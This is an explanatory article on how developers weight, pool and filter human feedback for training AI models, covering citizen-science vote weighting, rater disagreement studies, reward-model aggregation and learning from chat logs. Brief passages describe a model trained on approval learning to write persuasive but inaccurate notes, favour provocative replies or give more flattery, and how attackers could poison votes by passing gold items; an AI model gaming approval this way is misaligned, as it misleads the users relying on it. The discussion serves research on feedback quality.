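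About 37,000 people made 11 million classifications and reduced 430,000 images to 3,381 candidates, which went to a second round. The weighted system found around 90% of the simulated lenses in both rounds, with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weights, the system found fewer than 80% in the first round and fewer than 60% in the harder second round. The simulated lenses were fairly easy to see, so the figures for real lenses are probably lower. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) reports a considerable improvement from applying the same weighting to a search for short-lived objects in the sky.

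Weighting helps less when many people have already answered. Kosmala and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti from 96.4% to 98.6%, which still removed about three-fifths of the remaining errors.

Weighting also concentrates influence. In the first round of Space Warps, 1% of the volunteers, or 375 people, supplied 90% of the useful information, mainly because they classified far more images. This does no harm if they are right about lenses, but a vote on what people want from an AI model should not depend on so few people. A single mistake by a highly rated volunteer can also do more damage. One image without a lens had alternated between being rated likely and unlikely to contain one over 20 classifications, until a trusted volunteer's mistake turned it into a detection.

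### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

Suppose that the answer to a question is either yes or no, and that both are equally likely beforehand. One volunteer, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say no. The first volunteer's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other answers divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the three make their mistakes independently,

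odds of yes = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

The odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is yes, a probability of 80%, even though most of the volunteers said no. Over many questions, the majority of these three people would be right 79% of the time, and the weighted answer 90% of the time.

Someone who is right 20% of the time is also informative. When they say yes, the odds of yes are multiplied by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, just as they would be after a "no" from someone who is right 80% of the time. Marshall and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a volunteer who is always wrong would be as useful as one who is always right, provided the software accounts for this. An answer from someone who is right 50% of the time multiplies the odds by 1, so it carries no information.

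This calculation requires each person's accuracy, which a project without gold items doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate it for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
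2. Estimate each person's error rates as if those guesses were true.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

The table shows how this works for the same three volunteers, assuming that they have all answered a very large number of the same questions and that each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

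| Round | Estimated accuracy of the first volunteer | Estimated accuracy of the other two | Probability that the first is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The first round underrates the best volunteer because it treats the majority as correct. If the software then turned each probability into a firm decision, the majority answer would always stand and the estimates would never improve. Keeping the 31% as a probability lets later rounds correct the mistake, though Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

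The information comes from how often people agree. If two people make independent mistakes and are right with probabilities p and q, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Here the first volunteer agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce these figures. But the three volunteers must answer many of the same questions, because about 2,500 are needed to distinguish 52% agreement from the 50% expected by chance.

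Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produce the same figures, because people would agree with each other just as often if all their answers were reversed. We can therefore use agreement to divide the questions into two groups, but we can't tell from it which group is "yes". Something else has to settle that, and starting from the majority vote assumes that most people are right more often than not.

### When most of the labels are reversed

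In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tested what happens when that assumption fails. Fifty simulated users labelled 200 messages as safe or unsafe. Each message went to five users, so each user labelled about 20. Users were either helpers, who made mistakes 5% of the time, or trolls. Trolls made up half or nine-tenths of the users and corrupted 80% or 95% of their own labels. When corrupting a label, "diligent" trolls reversed it and "lazy" trolls chose one at random.

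Ilagan used latent class analysis, which, like Dawid and Skene's method, estimates each user's tendencies and sorts the messages into two groups. When 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the trolls were lazy instead, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

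The difference arises from how much information the labels contain. A diligent troll who reverses 95% of labels is right 5% of the time, so their labels are as informative as those of a helper who is right 95% of the time. A lazy troll who randomizes 95% of labels is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With 45 lazy trolls and five helpers, most messages have at most one informative label, which leaves little information for any method to recover.

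The anchor in this experiment was the assumption that most messages are safe. The software labeled the larger group "safe", which was correct because only 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe. Ilagan argues that a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time, but acknowledges that the assumption can fail in a small batch. If 30% of messages are unsafe overall, unsafe messages will outnumber safe ones in about one in 20 batches of ten messages, and the software would then reverse every label.

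This anchor doesn't work for a vote between two answers shown in random order, because the left answer should be better about half the time. Gold items, which are questions with known answers, are a more general solution. Even a few can show which group is which, as long as participants treat them like any other question.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build the same idea into a reward model. Their method gives each judge a trust value, t, and adds it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

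P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (s(A) − s(B))))

A positive t means the judge tends to prefer the answer with the higher score. If t is near zero, the judge's votes have almost no effect on the scores. If t is negative, training treats each vote as its opposite. Training estimates the trust values and the scores together. No two judges need to have seen the same pair, because all their votes train the same reward model.

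Reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every prediction unchanged, so the software still needs a way to choose between the two directions. Hosseini and colleagues start with every score at zero and equal trust in every judge, so the first step of training works like an ordinary vote and the majority of judges sets the direction. Training found the right direction in all 200 runs when three simulated judges were reliable and one reversed their preferences, but the wrong direction in all 200 when one was reliable and three reversed theirs.

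The starting scores affected the result almost as much as the judges did. With three reliable judges and one reversed judge, training found the right direction in only 36% of runs when the scores started at large random values. These values favoured some judges before anyone had voted, and training then reinforced that bias.

The method helped in simulated robot tasks. When one of four judges reversed every vote, a robot arm still learned to sweep an object into a hole about 85% of the time, while a standard method that weighted all judges equally almost never succeeded. A judge who reversed only some votes received little weight rather than negative weight. The method assumes that the judges share one goal. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people hold different values, reversing a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences.

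### Reliability weights in language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to the data used to train language models. Ordinary DPO treats a preference decided by three votes to two the same as one decided by five to nil. The paper's method first estimates each rater's reliability and the likely verdict on each pair of answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie). It then drops the ties and weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable raters agree.

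Agreement is 1 minus the entropy of the weighted votes, a standard measure of how evenly they are divided. It is 1 when the votes are unanimous, 0 when they are evenly split, and only 0.03 when equally reliable raters split three to two. Another formula converts agreement into a training weight that is never less than half the maximum, so disputed pairs count for less but are still used.

The researchers trained models on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 raters. They tested the models on two benchmarks where an AI judge compares the models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives the win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

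| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs raters were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights, without the reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates, without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reliability estimates. They also increased the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out doubtful pairs. A much simpler method, dropping the pairs that raters themselves were unsure about, gave about half of the full improvement on Arena-Hard. The gains also varied with the training method and benchmark. A Qwen model trained with DPO gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about one on Arena-Hard, but with another training method it gained seven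 points on AlpacaEval 2.

A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who made each judgment. Huang and colleagues treated all the judgments listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The method still usually helped. They found that scores differed between positions, which may explain part of the gain, but the result also suggests that the method can be useful without identifying reliable individuals.

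These were recruited raters, many of whom judged a large number of pairs. Even so, the raters with the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref were mainly people who had judged too few pairs for their reliability to be estimated. With public feedback, most participants would judge too few.

### What changes when people judge AI answers

A galaxy has a true shape that volunteers can get right or wrong, but many prompts have no right answer. Estimating raters' error rates on those prompts penalises unusual tastes, just as filtering by agreement does. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but their weights still reduce a dissenter's influence.

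Public feedback also lacks redundancy. A pair of answers on Arena usually gets one vote, and most voters there have little track record. Even if someone voted on three gold items and got them all right, that result would be only about 3.4 times as likely from a person who is right 90% of the time as from one who is right 60% of the time. The method of Hosseini and colleagues needs only one vote per pair, but each judge in their basic tests supplied 256 votes.

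A developer can create redundancy by showing each answer in a sample to several people. This requires care with privacy because, as Ilagan notes, the messages may come from users' own conversations. It also changes what the votes measure, since other people can check whether an answer gives the right boiling point of ethanol but can't know whether the answer was what the original user needed.

Shared habits are a more serious problem, because Dawid and Skene's method assumes that people make independent mistakes once the true answer is fixed. Suppose the longer of two answers is the more accurate one 60% of the time. Two participants always vote for the longer answer without reading, and a third reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. The two who don't read agree on every pair, while the careful reader agrees with them 58% of the time. From these figures, the agreement formula estimates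 that the non-readers are 100% accurate and the careful reader is 58% accurate. The method would then always choose the longer answer.

Gold items can reveal this habit, but only if they include pairs where the shorter answer is right. If the developer's known answers are all long and thorough, people who don't read the answers will still pass. Volunteers can also influence each other. Space Warps let people read a discussion of an image before classifying it, which helped them learn but meant their answers weren't strictly independent.

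Some people who rate AI models also have something to gain from a false vote. By contrast, according to Swanson and colleagues, volunteers on Zooniverse, which hosts Snapshot Serengeti, mostly want to contribute to science, and few people would benefit from mislabelling a zebra. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberate data poisoning as a growing risk even for citizen science.

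Weighting votes by estimated accuracy can help an attacker who lies about only one product. If they answer every gold item honestly, they may earn an estimated accuracy of 95%, and each of their votes, including the false ones, will then multiply the odds by 19. Capping how much any one person can shift the result limits the damage, but it also loses some of the benefit of an expert's vote.

These methods work best when the developer asks a narrow question with an answer that somebody could check.

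| Question for participants | Can the methods recover an answer? |
|---|---|
| Does the linked source contain this claim? | Yes, with several votes per claim, gold items and expert review |
| Is this translation accurate? | Mostly, if enough participants know both languages |
| Does this message break a written safety rule? | Mostly, but experts should decide borderline cases |
| Does this code pass its tests? | Yes, but running the code is cheaper and more reliable |
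| Which of these two poems is better? | No, though gold items can still catch people who don't read them |

Accuracy on one subject doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. A nurse may be reliable about drug doses but no better than anyone else about tax. Marshall and colleagues considered measuring volunteers' skill separately for different types of lens. A developer could likewise measure people's skill separately for each subject, but each person would then have to judge more gold items.

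For factual questions, experts should check some answers on which everyone agreed as well as those that caused disagreement. Suppose five participants check each of 10,000 claims. Experts could review every three-to-two split and 200 randomly chosen claims from the rest. If they found ten errors in those 200, the error rate among claims with little disagreement would be about 5%, give or take three percentage points. The random sample can reveal mistakes that participants share, which no weighting of their votes would expose.

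## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

When people disagree about a factual claim, someone can check who was wrong. But when five people split three to two over which of two replies is better, the two in the minority may not have made a mistake. A split can have four causes. Some voters may have misread an answer or hit the wrong button. The prompt may have been ambiguous, so voters interpreted it differently. Voters may want different things, such as brevity or detail. Or some may have no settled preference and would vote differently tomorrow.

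It is sensible to let the majority outvote people who made mistakes, but when the minority wants something different, outvoting them means deciding whose wishes count. A developer who treats their votes as noise makes that decision without noticing.

### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause of the split | Ask the same people again | Ask for their reasons | Change the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
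| Error | Most repeat their vote, and slips disappear | Some describe things the answer doesn't contain | Little changes |
| Ambiguous prompt | Most repeat their vote | They describe different tasks | The split shrinks once the prompt is specific |
| Different values or tastes | Most repeat their vote | They see the same features but weigh them differently | Little changes |
| No settled preference | Many change their vote | Reasons are vague or change too | Votes shift with wording or order |

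Asking the same people again is especially useful because it compares each person with themselves rather than with the majority. Suppose 60% of votes go to answer A. If everyone has a firm view and clicks correctly, everyone votes the same way the second time. If nobody has a view and each vote is random, with a 60% chance of going to A, only 52% of people repeat their vote (0.6² + 0.4²). If people have firm views but hit the wrong button 10% of the time, 82% repeat it (0.9² + 0.1²). The test doesn't detect people who misread the answer the same way twice, and the gap between votes must be long enough for people to forget their first one.

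Agreement within groups helps separate different values from random error. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of one and 30% of the other call an answer safe, so 60% of people do overall. Two people then agree 70% of the time on average if they are from the same group, and 34% of the time if they are from different groups. If group made no difference, both figures would be 52%. But members of a group can also share a mistake, such as misunderstanding a foreign idiom. The developer also has to know which groups matter.

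### How often recruited raters disagree

Three studies measured disagreement among people recruited by researchers, so trolling is unlikely to explain most of it. Carelessness is still possible, since paid workers may rush.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

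They then read samples of the divided pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair can have several, and the table gives the main ones.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

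In one ambiguous prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the software in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. The user could have wanted either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Their figures only partly support this, because they inferred the causes from the text, where a difference in length is visible but a careless click is not. Three of the researchers also independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.6, where chance would give 0. The study does show that pairs that divided raters usually contain something reasonable people could disagree about.

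People also disagree about what is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States, recruited across age and ethnic groups, judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Even after the researchers removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, the remaining 104 often disagreed.

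A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random slips are unlikely to produce such a one-sided gap. Either the experts applied a stricter standard or most raters missed the same harms, and adding a hundred more raters of the same kind would not show which.

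Among ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, but white raters did by two others. A developer who relied on a single measure could therefore misjudge which group has a shared view. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the world, with 1,500 paid raters from 75 countries who talked with 21 models. Raters wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". One Llama model ranked seven places lower among raters from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so part of these regional shifts may be chance.

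Some of the disagreement could come from people asking different questions. To check this, Kirk and colleagues found near-identical prompts from different raters, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked. Preferences still differed even on these prompts.

In the US sample, the most popular model was a rater's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four answers on the screen. It therefore had broad appeal, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. When 100 white Americans chose the model, the outcome was better for the US sample as a whole than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but worse for people who weren't white.

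### Whether a rating reflects a preference at all

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgments of AI answers are like this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They say developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

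They divide ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each. A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference, and developers should discard it or give it little weight. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so developers should ask a better question and use the rating cautiously. A measurement artifact results from a confusing task, which developers should fix. Only genuine preferences are ready for training, and if they conflict, developers should represent the conflict.

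To look for the first two types, Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 pairs were non-attitudes and 32% were constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to pairs selected for their inconsistent scores, not to all ratings.

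Rewording a prompt had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 71% of scores changed by 15 points or less, but 17% changed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version. The paper's overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is less useful because it includes pairs that the researchers expected people to score differently.

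PRISM's design could also explain some of the repeats. Raters scored several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might get 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three friendlier ones. A rater could use the slider inconsistently in this way even if their preferences stayed the same. A pairwise vote on the same two answers avoids this problem.

Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with differing values, would object that apparent noise may be a minority's view. This objection is strong against methods that measure reliability by agreement with other people, as Dawid and Skene's method does when opinions differ. It is weaker against repeat tests, which check whether people give the same answer when asked again, because someone who always prefers the short answer passes easily even if nearly everyone else disagrees.

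Even filtering raters with a repeat test can remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results, but the filter may have favoured strict people over permissive ones as well as careful people over careless ones. A person who gives every alarming prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent, while someone who weighs each case may vary more.

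The study found that age, politics and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably didn't disproportionately exclude any demographic group. It didn't test whether removing inconsistent people produces a better reward model. Until someone does, developers have good reason to run repeat tests and check whose votes would be removed, but little reason to delete those votes automatically. Two people who pass the test may still be answering different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "comforting".

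### What pooling does to divided votes

When people really want different things, a standard reward model still gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of votes each answer wins.

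| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, but B gets the most votes across all the comparisons, so training favours B. When fitted to these votes, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that B would get 58% of the votes against A, although A actually gets 60%.

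*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average share of the actual votes. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every rival, so an answer with a larger average share must have a higher score.

The proof assumes plenty of votes, spread evenly over the possible pairs, and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models score all answers with one network, so the rule holds only approximately for them. The outcome also depends on which answers people compare. Without C, A would win 60 to 40. Including C makes B the winner, even though C is nobody's first choice. Near-copies of an answer can distort the scores in a similar way, and language models produce near-copies easily.

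Voters could exploit the rule too. If just over a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's sum would fall below 1.2 and training would favour A. They would still vote honestly whenever A is one of the two answers, so the troll filters would probably miss them.

A developer could instead take the majority verdict on each pair and train on those verdicts. This would rank A first, because it wins both its contests. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do combine raters' judgments this way. They rarely can with public votes, because most pairs get only one vote.

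Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the answers are for. If the model must give everyone the same answer and A's opponents find it unacceptable, B is a fair compromise because it is everyone's first or second choice. If A is accurate and B is merely inoffensive, choosing B is a mistake. The rule tends to favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. If the model could give A to the people who want it and B to the rest, a compromise would be unnecessary.

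Neither the Borda count nor a majority vote accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students pay for college. Suppose a paragraph about the grants costs 80 users one unit of benefit each and gives 20 users ten units each. The total gain of 200 units exceeds the total loss of 80, but users would vote against the paragraph 80 to 20.

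More votes won't fix this, because the researchers prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer has the greatest average benefit. They also warn that simply giving more weight to stronger feelings could produce a system that serves the people with the most extreme preferences.

Pooling feedback is safer for preferences that everyone shares. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) considered users who have different goals but all care strongly about avoiding unsafe behaviour. They proved that, with enough data, a single reward model trained on their pooled feedback ranks safe behaviour above unsafe. In simulated control tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model learned this ranking but also overrated whatever else the large group wanted.

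Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can reverse even a preference that everyone shares. This can happen because the same few parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons.

### Training on a divided vote

One remedy is to preserve the distribution of opinion by having the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful answer for some pairs and the less harmful answer for others. They mixed the two kinds of pair without labeling them for the reward model. They then gave the model jailbreak prompts, each paired with one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

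An ordinary reward model preferred the unsafe answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted a spread of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that spread, preferred the unsafe answer 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When the same model ranked answers by their average score instead, it preferred the unsafe answer 32% of the time. The improvement therefore came from penalizing answers that might be bad, which the model could do because it predicted a spread.

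Divided pairs are harder to find when opinions differ on many things at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on MultiPref and tested whether it could distinguish a sharply divided pair from one on which raters agreed. It ranked the two correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. The new model is an improvement, since it picked the preferred answer as accurately as the ordinary one, but 62% is too low to rely on for any particular pair.

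The usual public data also don't distinguish indifference from conflict. If each person votes once and the result is a 50-50 split, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about how people choose. To use this method, a developer would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

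Separate reward models for groups or individuals avoid the compromise. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* describes a system that writes a short summary of each user's preferences and past conversations and gives it to the reward model along with the answer. This suits tastes such as length and formatting, where one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else. Personalization is a bad way to settle facts, and someone who rewards flattery would presumably get more of it.

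If one model has to serve several groups, the developer can score answers for each group and then combine the scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways to combine them. On a task of ranking options as different groups would, the best method reached an average match of 0.61, against 0.38 for a model trained on the whole population's average preferences. That model also learned by a different method, so the way of combining scores may not explain the whole gap.

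Abstaining can mean leaving pairs that people disagree about out of the training data, or teaching the model to ask what the user meant. Asking makes sense when a prompt is ambiguous, but the developer's own tests may penalise it. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to answers that asked for clarification and 8.5 to answers that covered several possible meanings. The judge also picked a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. If the disputed pairs are dropped, however, the model learns nothing from people about the questions on which they differ most.

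The last remedy favours answers that people approve of across a divide. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

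predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The software estimates all the terms from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing the note's viewpoint, and the site ranks notes by the separate helpfulness term.

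Suppose there are two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the first supplies 80% of the ratings. Note X is liked by 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second, while note Y is liked by 60% of both. The raw average favours X, by 74% to 60%. The formula attributes most of X's lead to its viewpoint and scores it at the midpoint between the camps, 50%, so Y wins with 60%. Unlike the Borda count, the formula doesn't let the larger camp win through numbers alone. But the software needs many ratings from the same people on the same notes to work out who usually disagrees, and private conversations with a chatbot don't provide them.

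Li and colleagues proposed using the rule as a training reward. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note, and the language model would be trained to raise the helpfulness term calculated from those predictions. They warn that the language model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a uniform, inoffensive style. To counter the second problem, they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new.

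X has since put a related system into use. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that drafts notes with two models, ordinary Grok and a version trained further on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that volunteers rated helpful enough to show widely, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. This shows that an AI system can win approval from people on different sides of a divide on a large scale.

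The 52% figure is weak evidence that the training works, because it measures the whole system. The note writer also predicts which posts are likely to earn a successful note, drafts up to three notes with each model, filters the drafts, and deletes notes that are doing badly. When drafts from both models pass the filters, it always submits the one from the specially trained model. This suggests that its makers consider that model better, but doesn't show by how much.

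Approval across camps doesn't prove that a claim is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the notes volunteers approve, but a model trained to win their approval has more opportunity to find claims that both camps wrongly believe. Requiring approval across camps can also fail a minority with different needs. If well-off students consistently marked Pell Grant advice as unhelpful, the rule would count against that advice, however much it helped the students who needed it.

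## Learning from what users write in conversations

A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so there are no other judgments to combine with that reader's, but the reader may explain what is wrong with the answer. Someone who types "that's not long enough for a two-kilo chicken" has identified the fault, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. Chat logs contain many such messages, but researchers disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

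### How often users explain what they wanted

In WildChat, a log of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, people often ask again and add a correction or a missing detail. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages and found that 26.5% were retries of this kind. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.3% praised the answer. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with added feedback. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are much rarer, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share of users who give them at 1% to 3%.

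The amount of feedback in a log depends on how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues found that about 45% of follow-up messages are retries or praise. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages, probably because they counted any request for information missing from the answer as feedback.

Software also misses much of the feedback in conversations. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback people had labelled, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models probably do better, but a developer who plans to train on detected complaints should first compare the detector's output with human labels.

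### Early attempts with BlenderBot 3

In 2023 Meta retrained its research chatbot on conversations with the public, including trolls. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. In trials on a smaller model, training on the conversations alone helped little. The model started with 83% good responses, which fell to 79% when it was trained to imitate users' messages and rose only to 84% when it was trained to imitate the chatbot's earlier responses. Using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly gave 85%.

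The large gains came from using a reward model to label the whole log. A reward model trained only on the public's thumbs gave 89.5%. One also trained on crowdworkers' labels and safety data gave 94.5% after two rounds. These trial figures probably overstate the gain, because that second reward model also did the scoring. Meta's researchers didn't use the comments people typed to explain a thumbs-down.

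Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used what users did next as feedback instead of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained software to predict, from the conversation and the chatbot's response, whether the user would reply, reply at length, or sound joyful. The chatbot then drafted 20 responses and sent the one with the highest score. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new response minus the percentage in which they preferred the ordinary chatbot's.

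| Predicted reaction | Lead, in points | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

People reply to provocation, so choosing chatbot responses that are likely to get replies can favor provocative ones. Choosing responses likely to get joyful replies avoided this, but raised the share that asked the user an off-topic question from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues add that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. They changed only which draft the chatbot sent and did not retrain the model.

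All of these signals discard most of what the user wrote. For example, "Thanks, but the second step is wrong" might count as a reply, a short reply or a positive reply, but none of those labels records which step to fix.

### The dispute over complaints

Liu and colleagues tried to use the content of users' complaints. They collected 20,000 conversations with dissatisfied users from each of two logs, WildChat and Arena's. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, then answered the prompts again to produce two training sets. For one set it was given only the user's request, and for the other it was also given the original answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The two benchmarks below use different scales, and higher is better on both.

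| Model and log | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Arena | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, Arena | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, whose longer questions come from real users. Learning from complaints left Vicuna below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any of this training.

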